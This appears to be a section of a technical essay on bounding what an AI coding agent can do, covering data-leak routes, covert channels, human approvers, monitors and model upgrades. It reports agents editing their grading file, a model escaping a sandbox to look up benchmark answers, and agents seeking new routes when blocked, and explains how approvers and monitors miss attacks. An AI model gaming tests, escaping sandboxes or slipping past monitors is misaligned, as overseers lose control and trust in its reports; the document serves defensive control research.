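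Bob's authority depends on how Alice behaves, so calculating it exactly would mean predicting what every program along the way will do. Miller considers two upper bounds. One uses only the connections and assumes that every program passes on anything it can. This is easy to compute and safe, but it rejects many harmless arrangements. The other also uses what we know about some of the programs, for example that Alice writes only dates, and assumes the worst about the rest. In symbols,

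$$\text{actual authority} \subseteq \text{bound using some behaviour} \subseteq \text{bound using connections alone}$$

Miller classes every check based on permissions alone as unsafe, including one that counts all the permissions Bob could later acquire. Bob can cause changes to the password file without permission to write to it, so he may never acquire that permission. Miller also finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. The difference is large for an agent, because removing its email tool reduces its permissions but may leave its authority unchanged. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of Miller's bounds.

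Careful security practice can make a list of permissions misleading. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, discusses a forwarding program that Alice places between Bob and a resource so that she can cut off his access later. Bob has permission to use the forwarder but not the resource. If someone damages the resource and a security officer asks for a list of everyone with permission to use it, Bob won't be on the list.

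Miller and Shapiro study systems in which a program can act only through references it holds, and can get new references only by creating something or from programs it is already connected to. Two groups with no connection between them therefore stay unconnected, because no program is connected to both. They compare this to a calculator in a sealed box, whose owner can see that no wires come out. The argument doesn't depend on the programs' goals or capabilities. But Miller and Shapiro set aside covert and side channels, so the argument covers only the connections the system is designed to provide.

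### Routes from an agent to the outside

An agent's authority can exceed its permissions in several ordinary ways. The company includes one of these routes in the closure by adding a rule for what happens at its other end.

| Route | Example at the coding company | What the rule should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | The harness posts the agent's answers on a page that a contractor can read | Anything the agent has read can reach the contractor |
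| People | An engineer carries out steps that the agent recommends | Anything the engineer can do |
| Shared files and memory | A later session, which has email, reads the agent's notes | Anything the later session can do |
| Other agents | The agent passes a summary to an agent that publishes release notes | Publication of the summary |
| Services | A program mails every new file in a reports folder to the contractor | Anything the agent can read and then write can leave |

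The text output should be checked first because removing tools can't block it. With the contractor's page in place, read access alone is enough to cause the leak. If the other tools keep their original rules, the minimal unsafe sets become {read}, {shell} and {write, test}, and six of the 32 configurations are safe instead of 19. Removing email no longer makes any unsafe configuration safe. If the harness also puts a customer record in the context, an agent with no tools can leak it.

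A service is less obvious, because it acts on text that nobody addressed to it. If only the reports program is present, {read, write} becomes a minimal unsafe set, and eight configurations are safe. The company's preferred configuration, {read, write, test}, contains that set, so it is no longer safe even though its tools haven't changed. The new danger comes entirely from a program that someone else installed.

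*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) shows how to compute a bound for shared files and other agents from the connections between agents. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct links count in both directions, since an agent that only delegates a task still reads the result. An agent's effective reach is its own actions plus those of every agent it can get to by following arrows. Because the later session can read the coding agent's notes, the coding agent's reach includes that session's email tool, even if the two never run at the same time. The method also catches leaks between agents whose tool sets are safe separately but not combined.

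Parisel's method leaves out arrows whose estimated impact falls below a threshold the company chooses. This helps reviewers focus on serious cases, but it can hide a real route. In one of the paper's examples, two agents share a queue, but the method draws no arrow in one direction because the estimated impact is too low. A company that wants an upper bound should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every listed connection.

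Passing work between agents can also obscure who asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that compares an agent's actions with what the user requested. Inside a sub-agent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back. The first check can block the task, but the second only attaches a warning.

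### Approvers as a barrier

Companies often respond to these routes by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Rushby's work includes similar policies, where information may flow from one part of a system to another only through a named intermediary. His example is a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, but the address goes through a separate bypass because the network needs to read it. The plain deletion test is too strict here, because deleting the sender's actions is bound to change the output. Rushby's version allows an action to affect the receiver only if the intermediary acts in between.

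Such a policy guarantees that everything passes through the intermediary, but not that the intermediary stops anything. Rushby treats the intermediary's required behavior as a separate problem. A company that sends every outgoing message through a manager satisfies the policy even if the manager never refuses one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

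Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached a fiftieth request may have differed from the rest. But the drop fits the explanation that people stop reading requests after approving many of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they do examine some kinds of request, although they may have rejected plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

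The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own code. A manager who sees two requests a week to send out customer data might do much better. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the overlap it reports, we can work out that the testers and the check both caught 137 commands, the testers alone caught six, and neither caught 110. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0%, with the check alone, to only 89.6%.

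Given these figures, the company should assume in a structural bound that the agent can obtain approval. The set {read, email} remains unsafe even if a manager has to approve each email, because the manager could approve one that leaks data. Requiring approval may make a leak much less likely, but any figure for how much less likely is a tested bound, as is the automatic check's 89%. The company also shouldn't assume that an approver's refusal rate under one configuration will hold under another, because a change of tools can change how many requests the approver sees, and the approver may then read them differently. By contrast, a filter that refuses every outside address does so regardless of how many requests it receives. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the review as a guarantee.

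### Why testing can't show that there are no channels

Trials can reveal a channel but can't rule one out. If the contractor's answer changes when we delete the agent's commands, there is a channel, but if it stays the same, we have checked only one pair of sequences out of an unlimited number. Watching runs one at a time is weaker still. Requirements on information flow concern relationships between several runs, so a monitor that examines each run separately can't determine whether they are met (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). Agents also sometimes look for another route when one is blocked, so an agent may later use a channel that it didn't use in any trial.

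A proof can do better, but only for the channels in its model. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and offered the examples as the full range Lampson could think of. A company can therefore defend a claim such as "the agent can't send customer data through its answers, its files, other agents or the reports program, if these components work as described" more rigorously than the claim that the agent has no other way to send the data out.

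Where closing a channel costs too much, Lampson suggests limiting how much information it can carry. Restricting the form of a bill, for example, could reduce what it reveals to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an outsider can distinguish at most $N$ different messages each time the agent uses a channel, then $k$ uses carry at most

$$k \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

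Limiting how much information an agent can leak each day protects large files much better than short secrets. Suppose the contractor sees whether each of the agent's test runs passed or failed, and the company publishes exactly 20 results every midnight. Each result has two possible values, so the results carry at most 20 bits a day. A one-megabyte customer file contains eight million bits, so copying it out would take 400,000 days, or about 1,100 years. But a 128-bit encryption key would take only a week, and a single result could reveal whether a particular person is a customer.

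The calculation has to include everything the outsider can distinguish. If the company published each result as soon as the run finished, the contractor would also see when it finished. An agent that could choose any minute of an hour could send almost six more bits with each result. Publishing at midnight, a form of Lampson's masking, removes this choice. Random delays would help less, because a sender can repeat a message until it gets through the noise. As Lampson points out, noise slows a covert channel but doesn't close it as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver observes.

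Limiting how much information an agent can send also doesn't limit the harm it can cause. If an engineer will delete a database when the agent answers "yes", one bit is enough to get it deleted. When a route leads to people or services with powers of their own, the company still has to list what those people or services can do in response.

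## Keeping the model fixed, or knowing when that matters

The coding company or its provider will eventually replace the model. A structural bound will still hold because it covers every sequence of calls the harness would carry out. A tested bound comes from observing one model, so it is only weak evidence about the next.

| Claim about the coding agent | Kind of bound | If a model changes |
|---|---|---|
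| No sequence of calls gets customer data out | Structural | Still holds |
| The agent leaked nothing in 1,000 trial runs | Tested | Needs new trials |
| A language model that screens outgoing email blocks 95% of leaks | Tested | Needs new trials if either the agent's model or the screening model changes |

If the email screen is a language model, its reliability depends on its own weights and on what the agent's model writes. The screen is easy to misclassify because it is software that sits between the agent and the outside world.

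### What a general tool costs

Structural bounds are most useful when the tools are narrow. The five-tool example has six capabilities, counting the leak. An agent with only the file reader can reach one of them, so the bound excludes the other five for any model. If the block on outgoing connections has a hole, an agent with only the shell can reach all six, and the bound excludes nothing. The company may still have good reason to expect no leak, but that reason is the agent's behavior in trials, which depends on the model's weights.

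Most companies accept this trade because a coding agent that can't run code isn't much use. They can often keep a structural bound for the worst outcome. If outgoing connections are properly blocked, an agent with the read, write and test tools can't leak customer data, whichever model it uses. It can still delete the source code or add a bug, and the company relies on trials for those outcomes. The company should record which kind of bound covers each outcome, so that whoever upgrades the model knows which claims to check again.

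### An upgrade that more than doubled a hacking score

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score rose even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

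Three months earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, had found K3 significantly weaker than the leading models at hacking. A company that relied on that finding would have lost its evidence by upgrading to K3.1 Pro, even if it kept the same harness and tools.

The upgrade leaves $\mathrm{Reach}$ unchanged, but it can expose a mistake in how the company calculated it. Suppose the test machine has an unknown flaw that lets a program open an outgoing connection. Then the rule "shell → email" was true all along, but nobody had written it down. A model that is better at exploiting flaws is more likely to find the flaw. Constantin notes that K3 had escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. So it makes sense to review the list of rules before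 installing a much stronger model, even though a correct structural bound doesn't depend on the model.

### Why the same weights can behave differently

Keeping the weights fixed is necessary for reusing a tested bound, but it isn't enough when the tools change, because the tool list is part of the model's input. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface builds a system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, from the tool definitions, tool settings and developer's instructions. Anthropic recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences, including when to use it. Removing the email tool therefore also removes the description and advice that came with it from the model's input.

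To apply a tested bound to a smaller configuration, the company needs a stronger premise, which is that the model behaves as if unused additions were not there. Let $p(a \mid h, c)$ be the probability that the model chooses action $a$ under configuration $c$ after the history $h$, where stopping also counts as an action. Suppose $c \le c'$, and let $\varepsilon(h)$ be the probability that the model uses one of the added tools next. The premise is that, after any history without added tools, every action available under $c$ satisfies

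$$p(a \mid h, c') = (1 - \varepsilon(h))\, p(a \mid h, c)$$

In other words, the model sometimes picks an added tool, but otherwise it chooses among the old actions in the same proportions as before.

If $\varepsilon(h)$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ and a run has at most $n$ steps, each run possible under $c$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ times as likely under $c'$ as under $c$. This also requires the surroundings to respond in the same way. If a harmful outcome has probability $q$ under the larger configuration, its probability under the smaller one is then at most

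$$\frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)^n}$$

Suppose the agent leaks data in 0.1% of runs with all its tools, and at each step has at most a 20% chance of using a tool that the company plans to remove. The upper bound on its leak rate after removal is about 0.9% for runs of up to ten steps, but about 80% for runs of up to 30 steps, which provides almost no assurance. So a tested bound can transfer poorly even when the premise holds exactly. If the agent always starts by using a tool that will be removed, such as the shell to search the source code, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the trials provide no information about how it would behave without that tool.

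The premise fails if the description of an unused tool affects the agent's other choices. For example, an email tool described as "for customer correspondence" might prompt the agent to open the customer file, even if it never sends an email. In experiments, models have reacted to tools they don't use.

Documents in the context are even harder to handle, because the model reads all of them and has no separate step where it could leave one unused. The premise would hold only if a document made no difference to the model's choices, and then there would be little reason to include it. The company therefore has to test each substantially different context separately.

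### What else has to stay the same

A tested bound depends on everything that affects the model's choices, much of which can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

| What has to stay fixed | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular use | An engineer retrains the model and installs it under the old name |
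| Sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words | The provider updates the software that runs the model |
| Reasoning budget, or how much the model may think before acting | A product update changes the default |
| Instructions | The harness's developer edits the system prompt |
| Persistent memory | The agent saves notes, and the harness adds them to later sessions |
| Learned skills | The agent writes down a procedure and follows it in later tasks |

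Some model names are aliases that point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a guide to Claude Code from when Opus 4.8 was current, the alias "opus" meant Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own interface, Opus 4.7 on Claude Platform on AWS and Opus 4.6 on three other cloud platforms. Two teams with identical settings on different services could therefore run different models. Claude Code could also switch automatically from Opus to the smaller Sonnet model after heavy use, and a skill's settings could override the reasoning budget while that skill ran.

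Anthropic has recommended specific versions for production use, since its aliases typically moved to a new version within a week of its release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a full model ID never change, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can. Updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Changes to the harness can have larger effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in spring 2026, none of which affected the programming interface that other developers use. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the agent kept working without a record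 of why it chose its earlier actions. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write less, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The problems affected the quality of the agent's work, and users complained about them. A change that made a rare leak slightly more likely would probably draw no complaints until the leak happened.

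Asking a model a fixed set of questions is an unreliable way to detect whether it has been replaced. In *Governed Individuation* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues gave 24 multiple-choice questions about acceptable behaviour to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, models from different companies. Both chose the intended answer to every question in all three repetitions, so their answers didn't distinguish them. Harder questions might have, but matching answers still wouldn't prove that the model was the same.

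Memory can also affect a structural bound. If the agent saves a password in its notes, a later session may be able to make calls that the company never meant to allow. The company can prevent this by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach, or account for it by treating every credential the agent could save as available in all later sessions.

### Authority that an agent earns under a fixed ceiling

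An agent that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so nobody can keep it fixed. Two proposals from 2026 instead fix a limit on the agent's effects and let almost everything else change.

Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant of authority should set three things at the start:

- an effect ceiling $B$, the most the agent may ever do under the grant;
- an initial authority $P_0 \subseteq B$, which it may use straight away;
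- a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives.

As the agent works, the system can propose a new authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$. Reductions always go through, while any other change needs evidence of a kind named in the grant, such as a record of successful repairs. In either case the monitor, a program outside the agent's control that checks its actions, cuts the proposal down to fit the ceiling:

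$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The coding company might set a ceiling of reading, writing and testing, start the agent with reading only, and add the other two permissions if it builds a good record. No record would be good enough to add email, because email is above the ceiling. If the company then replaced the model and the envelope didn't allow this, the monitor would suspend the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if the new model needed no additional permissions.

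For every action $a_t$ that the monitor admits, the proof combines three inclusions:

$$\text{actual effects of } a_t \;\subseteq\; \text{effects the monitor checked} \;\subseteq\; P_t \;\subseteq\; B$$

The first inclusion is an assumption, and it fails if a tool does more than the monitor accounts for. The middle inclusion is the monitor's admission test, and the last follows from cutting authority down to the ceiling. The full proof also requires that the monitor control every protected effect and that no sub-agent receive more authority than its parent.

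An agent that has earned only a little authority so far may be able to earn more. Zhang and Zhang calculate the limit on its authority with another closure, which starts from the initial authority and repeatedly adds anything that some behaviour under the authority collected so far could earn. If the agent can produce all the necessary evidence itself, the closure guarantees no limit below the ceiling. For example, if 20 passing tests earn permission to write files and the agent can choose 20 trivial tests, a company should, for security purposes, treat the agent as able to write from the start. Taking away unused authority reduces the harm from accidents, but it doesn't lower this limit, because the agent can earn the authority back.

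A lower limit requires evidence that the agent can't produce or influence. Zhang and Zhang's suggestions include a calendar date, an outside evaluation and a person's signature. A signature is the weakest of these, because the agent may write the request that persuades the person to sign, and people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

The proposed envelope lists permitted kinds of change one at a time and does not address the possibility that two permitted changes can be dangerous together. For example, a new software package and an edited settings file might together open a network connection. The monitor should therefore recompute what the agent can reach before each action and not rely on the list alone.

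### Learning kept apart from a certified limit

Qin and colleagues put the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and its effect ceiling $\ell_S$ in a file called the seed. Each time the agent starts, the system computes the seed's hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the seed does. The agent's weights, memory, skills and tool versions are outside the seed and may change freely.

Before a program $\pi$ runs in a situation $\sigma$, a verifier estimates its effects, $A(\pi, \sigma)$. A gate then allows the program only if

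$$A(\pi, \sigma) \sqsubseteq \ell_S$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "uses no more authority than". The central assumption is that nothing that learns can alter the seed, the gate or the store of operator signatures. Learning can then change what the agent proposes but not what the gate accepts.

Their main theorem limits the probability that any of $n$ checked actions exceeds the ceiling:

$$\Pr[\text{some action exceeds } \ell_S] \le \delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}$$

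The three terms are the probabilities that the verifier underestimates an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone substitutes a different seed with the same hash. Another theorem covers new skills that the agent builds from old ones, provided the verifier counts effects that arise only from the combination, such as sending out a secret read in an earlier step. A further theorem shows that the agent can't raise its own ceiling without forging the operator's signature or defeating the hash or the gate. Exchanging one permission for another also requires a signature, but lowering the ceiling doesn't.

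The theorem is independent of what the agent learns only if $\delta_A$ is a worst case over everything the agent could propose. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one program in a million. An agent that proposes programs at random will rarely propose such a program, but an agent that has learned of one can propose it every time. An average error rate measured with one agent is therefore another tested bound.

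Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small open models that had to repair faulty programs. When told repeatedly that their repairs were failing, the agents without the gate edited the file that graded them in all 12 runs of each model's hardest task. The gate blocked every such edit. They also disguised forbidden actions in 32 ways. A filter based on names let through 75% of the disguised actions, while a monitor that traced which files a program actually opened let through none.

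That monitor traces only files opened within the program's own process, so it would have to be extended to follow other programs started from a shell. The paper acknowledges that it has no sound verifier for fully open sets of actions. Leaving tool versions out of the seed is riskier than leaving out the weights, because an update can change a tool's effects and a verifier may be unable to detect what a remote tool does.

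| | Zhang and Zhang | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the ceiling | The user, with a new grant | The operator, with a signature |
| What happens when the model changes | The grant lapses unless its envelope allows the change | The agent continues under the same ceiling |
| Where the proof is most exposed | A monitor that underestimates what the agent can reach | A verifier that underestimates a program's effects |

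Their different treatment of a new model matters for harm an agent can do within its authority. For example, neither theorem prevents an agent that is allowed to write files from deleting the source code. If the company's confidence comes from trials of the old model, the better rule is to suspend the grant until someone has tested the new one.

### When to test again

Zhang and Zhang sort changes that can make a grant out of date into six overlapping classes. These cover the agent's control software and model, its capabilities, delegation, the phase of the task, the sources it trusts and the enforcement system. After any of the changes below, the coding company needs new trials wherever it relies on a tested bound, and after some it must also recompute the closure.

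| Change | Recompute the closure? |
|---|---|
| New model, version or fine-tuning | No, but review the rules if the model is much stronger |
| New sampling settings, reasoning budget or instructions | No |
| New memory or learned skill | Only if it brings a credential, or code that runs elsewhere or with other permissions |
| New tool, tool version or credential | Yes |
| Removed tool | No, if the premises of the replay proof hold and nothing depends on the tool's absence |
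| New sub-agent, or a sub-agent with different tools | Yes |
| New phase of the task, such as publishing code after testing it | Only if the harness now allows different calls |
| Change to a filter, sandbox or approval rule | Yes |

Testing after every new memory would be impractical for an agent that saves notes in each session. The company could instead restore an approved copy of the memory before each task, or let new notes accumulate and test them in batches before the agent uses them. It might not notice a provider's unannounced changes, so it should also repeat a fixed set of trials on a schedule. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but a company using Claude Code still needs its own trials for the outcomes it has forbidden.

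## Allowing for chance and for surroundings that react

The replay proof assumes that the same call in the same state always has the same result. With real tools, a download can time out, and a test can fail one time in ten for no visible reason. Once results vary, the question of whether an agent "can" leak customer data has three possible meanings.

| Question | What it asks about the leak |
|---|---|
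| Can it happen? | Does some sequence of available calls have any chance of leaking the data? |
| Can the agent ensure it? | Can the agent leak the data whatever chance and other people do? |
| How likely is it? | What is the probability of a leak under a given policy, or under the policy most likely to cause one? |

The claim about what can happen holds almost unchanged when the results of calls depend on chance. If a run can end in a leak under the smaller configuration, the agent can make the same calls under the larger one. As long as each call has the same chance of each result, the run has the same probability, so the leak is still possible. But the company learns little about its risk from this, because a leak is possible whether its probability is one in a billion or one in two.

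### What an agent can ensure

*A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) uses Coalition Logic, a formal language for describing what groups can guarantee. A group can ensure an outcome if its members have some combination of actions that brings it about whatever everyone else does. Otherwise, the group is unable to ensure it. We can treat chance as one more participant, whose "action" decides how a call turns out.

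Wang proves that if a large group can't ensure an outcome, no smaller group within it can. The same reasoning works for tools. An action that guarantees an outcome with fewer tools is still available with more, and it still guarantees the outcome as long as the other participants have no new responses. Removing tools therefore never adds to what an agent can ensure.

Several other inferences look just as natural but fail. The table adapts Wang's counterexamples to the coding company.

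| Tempting inference | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Neither of two agents can ensure a leak, so the pair can't | A transfer might start only when both agents request it |
| The agent can't ensure that Alice's record leaks, or that Bob's does, so it can't ensure a leak | A faulty tool might send out one of the two records at random |
| The agent can't ensure a leak, so the company can ensure there is none | The agent might have two connections, and the company's monitor might be able to watch only one |

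In the last case, the agent chooses a connection at the same time as the monitor chooses which one to watch. The agent can't ensure a leak, because the monitor may be watching whichever connection it picks, and the monitor can't ensure that it catches the agent. If both choose at random, the data gets out half the time.

Wang accordingly cautions that knowing that a system can't ensure harm doesn't completely guarantee safety, since some combination of actions may still lead to harm. The company needs the stronger claim that no combination of actions by anyone leads to harm. Wang proves that this is equivalent to all the participants together being unable to bring harm about, which is close to the reachability verdict of the earlier sections. The logic covers only one round of simultaneous choices, so it can't describe an agent that gains access over several calls.

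### Why the best achievable value can't rise

We can reason about likelihood by modeling the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

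Let $F$ be the forbidden states, and let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching $F$ from $s$ within $k$ calls. In $F$ the value is always 1. Outside $F$, $V_0(s) = 0$, and with more calls left the best policy takes whichever action leads to the best continuation:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

Now remove some actions, so that each state offers only $B(s) \subseteq A(s)$, and call the new values $W_k(s)$. (We assume the agent can always stop, so $B(s)$ is never empty.) With no calls left, the two values are equal. Suppose that $W_{k-1} \le V_{k-1}$ in every state. Then

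$$W_k(s) = \max_{a \in B(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, W_{k-1}(s') \;\le\; \max_{a \in B(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \;\le\; V_k(s)$$

The first inequality holds because each sum is a weighted average, and raising the values in it can't make it smaller. The second holds because $V_k$ takes the maximum over at least as many actions. By induction, removing actions never raises the highest achievable probability of harm.

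The result holds for any score, such as profit or the number of repaired bugs, and not only for harm. Every policy that uses only the remaining actions was available before the removal and scored the same then, so the best score can't rise. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) shows that with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so some policy achieves the best score.

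The proof assumes that the remaining actions keep the same outcome probabilities and that removing something never makes anything new available. *Symblicit algorithms for optimal strategy synthesis in monotonic Markov decision processes* (2014) builds a similar condition into its models. In its example, a monkey that can try to reach some bananas with a stick can still try if it is also holding other items.

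The same argument applies to the lowest achievable risk. Removing actions leaves fewer policies that complete a task, so the risk of the safest one can rise but not fall. Taking away tools can therefore reduce the maximum risk while increasing the minimum risk of completing the task. An agent that is free to do nothing can always keep the risk at its lowest, but then the company gets no work from it.

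### Why extra information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) point out in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that an ideal decision-maker can always ignore extra information. Every policy available without the information is still available with it, so the best result is at least as good.

Suppose the coding agent has to restart the company's test server, which is one of two identical-looking servers. With no information, its best policy succeeds half the time. With a colleague's note that is right 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time, and with a correct label it always succeeds. The note can't be better than the label for any task, because an agent with the label could produce an equally unreliable note by writing down the wrong server 10% of the time.

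Statisticians call the note a garbling of the label. By Blackwell's theorem (1953), for problems with finitely many possibilities, one source of information is at least as good as a second for every single-person decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. So if neither of two documents is a garbling of the other, each is more useful than the other for some decision. A developer who replaces one with the other can't assume the agent now knows less, even if the new document is shorter.

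### When the agent is not ideal

Both results compare the best policies, but a language model may follow a much worse one. It may misread a document that an ideal agent would ignore, or pick a poor tool when it has a better one. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that Blackwell's conclusion can fail for decision-makers with limited rationality.

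Suppose the coding agent regularly clears out old files and has two tools for the job. The careful tool checks whether any program still needs a file, and deletes something important in 1% of uses. The crude tool deletes everything whose name matches a pattern, and does the same damage in 20% of uses. The agent picks the careful tool 95% of the time, so the probability of harm in each use is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0195$$

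or 1.95%. If the company removes the careful tool and the agent uses the crude one every time, the probability rises to 20%, about ten times as high.

| For one clean-up | Both tools | Crude tool only |
|---|---|---|
| Can harm happen? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the agent ensure harm? | No | No |
| Highest risk under any policy that does the job | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest risk under any policy that does the job | 1% | 20% |
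| Risk under this agent's policy | 1.95% | 20% |

No new outcome became reachable, and the highest possible risk didn't rise. The agent had kept its risk well below that maximum by usually choosing the careful tool, which the company then removed. The bound on tested behaviour from the previous section allows for this. The agent used the removed tool 95% of the time, so the bound after removal is 1.95% divided by 0.05, or 39%.

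The increase depends on what the agent does instead. If it gave up whenever it would have used the careful tool, the risk of harm would fall to 1% per job, because the only remaining risk would come from the jobs where it already used the crude tool. Let $r$ be the share of the former careful jobs that the agent now does with the crude tool. The new risk is $0.20 \times (0.05 + 0.95r)$, which exceeds 1.95% when $r$ is above 5%. Even if the agent abandoned nine in ten of those jobs, removing the careful tool would increase the risk.

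An agent also repeats its tasks. If each use causes harm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful use in $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Risk per use | 1 use | 10 uses | 50 uses | 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1.95% | 1.95% | 17.9% | 62.6% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This result depends on failures being independent. If the crude tool always fails on a fifth of the company's machines and never on the others, repeating the job on one machine leaves the probability of any harm at 20%. However the failures are related, that probability can't exceed $np$, so a company that doesn't know the relationship can use $np$ as an upper bound.

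The formula also applies to imperfect safeguards. If a check misses 1% of dangerous commands, then by the formula an agent that tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, and gives this as a reason to limit what an agent can do rather than only supervise what it does.

### Secrets and lucky guesses

As the encrypted file in the first section showed, withholding a secret limits what an agent can do reliably, not what is possible. If the file's key is a random 128-bit number, which takes 32 characters to write in the usual notation, the model could type it by luck with probability

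$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

In practice, withholding such a key is excellent protection. Even an agent that tested a billion different keys a second for a century would have about one chance in $10^{20}$ of finding the right one.

Whether an agent can guess a secret depends largely on the secret's length. The earlier example had a trillion possible passphrases, and an agent that had a copy of the encrypted file and could test a billion passphrases a second would try them all in under 17 minutes. Limiting the number of attempts would help if the agent has no way around the limit. Many things that developers leave out of the context aren't secret. Omitting the location of the customer file, for example, does little if the agent can list the folders.

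A similar problem arises with the model's own random choices. At each step, a language model gives every token, which is a word or part of a word, a score $z_i$. The software usually turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token has some probability. If the software samples from the full list, every finite text has some probability too, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That includes every sequence of tool calls.

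If a model gives every token in a 20-token command a probability of 90%, it writes that command about 12% of the time. If it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand, it writes the command once in $10^{60}$ attempts on average. The command is possible in both cases, so a statement about which runs are possible doesn't distinguish a model that often deletes the source code from one that essentially never would.

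Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, and some always take the top one. Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero. Some texts then become impossible, but which ones depends on the weights, the settings and everything in the context. Rewording an instruction can make them possible again, so truncation isn't a dependable barrier. Statements about possible runs are most useful when they rule something out. If no sequence of calls leaks the data, the model can't leak it through tool calls, either by chance or on purpose.

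### Surroundings that react

All the comparisons so far hold the surroundings fixed. They fail if other people or programs treat the agent differently because of its configuration, as often happens in negotiations.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines someone who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to them. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the seller can hold out for more. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer does better because they have fewer options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives a similar example, in which a firm's owners profit by sending a manager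 with limited powers to negotiate.

This doesn't contradict the proof for Markov decision processes, because the proof assumes that the seller replies to each offer with the same probabilities whatever the buyer's authority, and here the restriction changes the replies. Schelling stresses that giving up flexibility is pointless unless the seller can see and understand the commitment. If the seller doesn't know about the limit, the limit can't change the seller's response to a given offer, and the proof applies again. A visible limit can also hurt the buyer, because there is no sale if the seller is already committed to $19,000.

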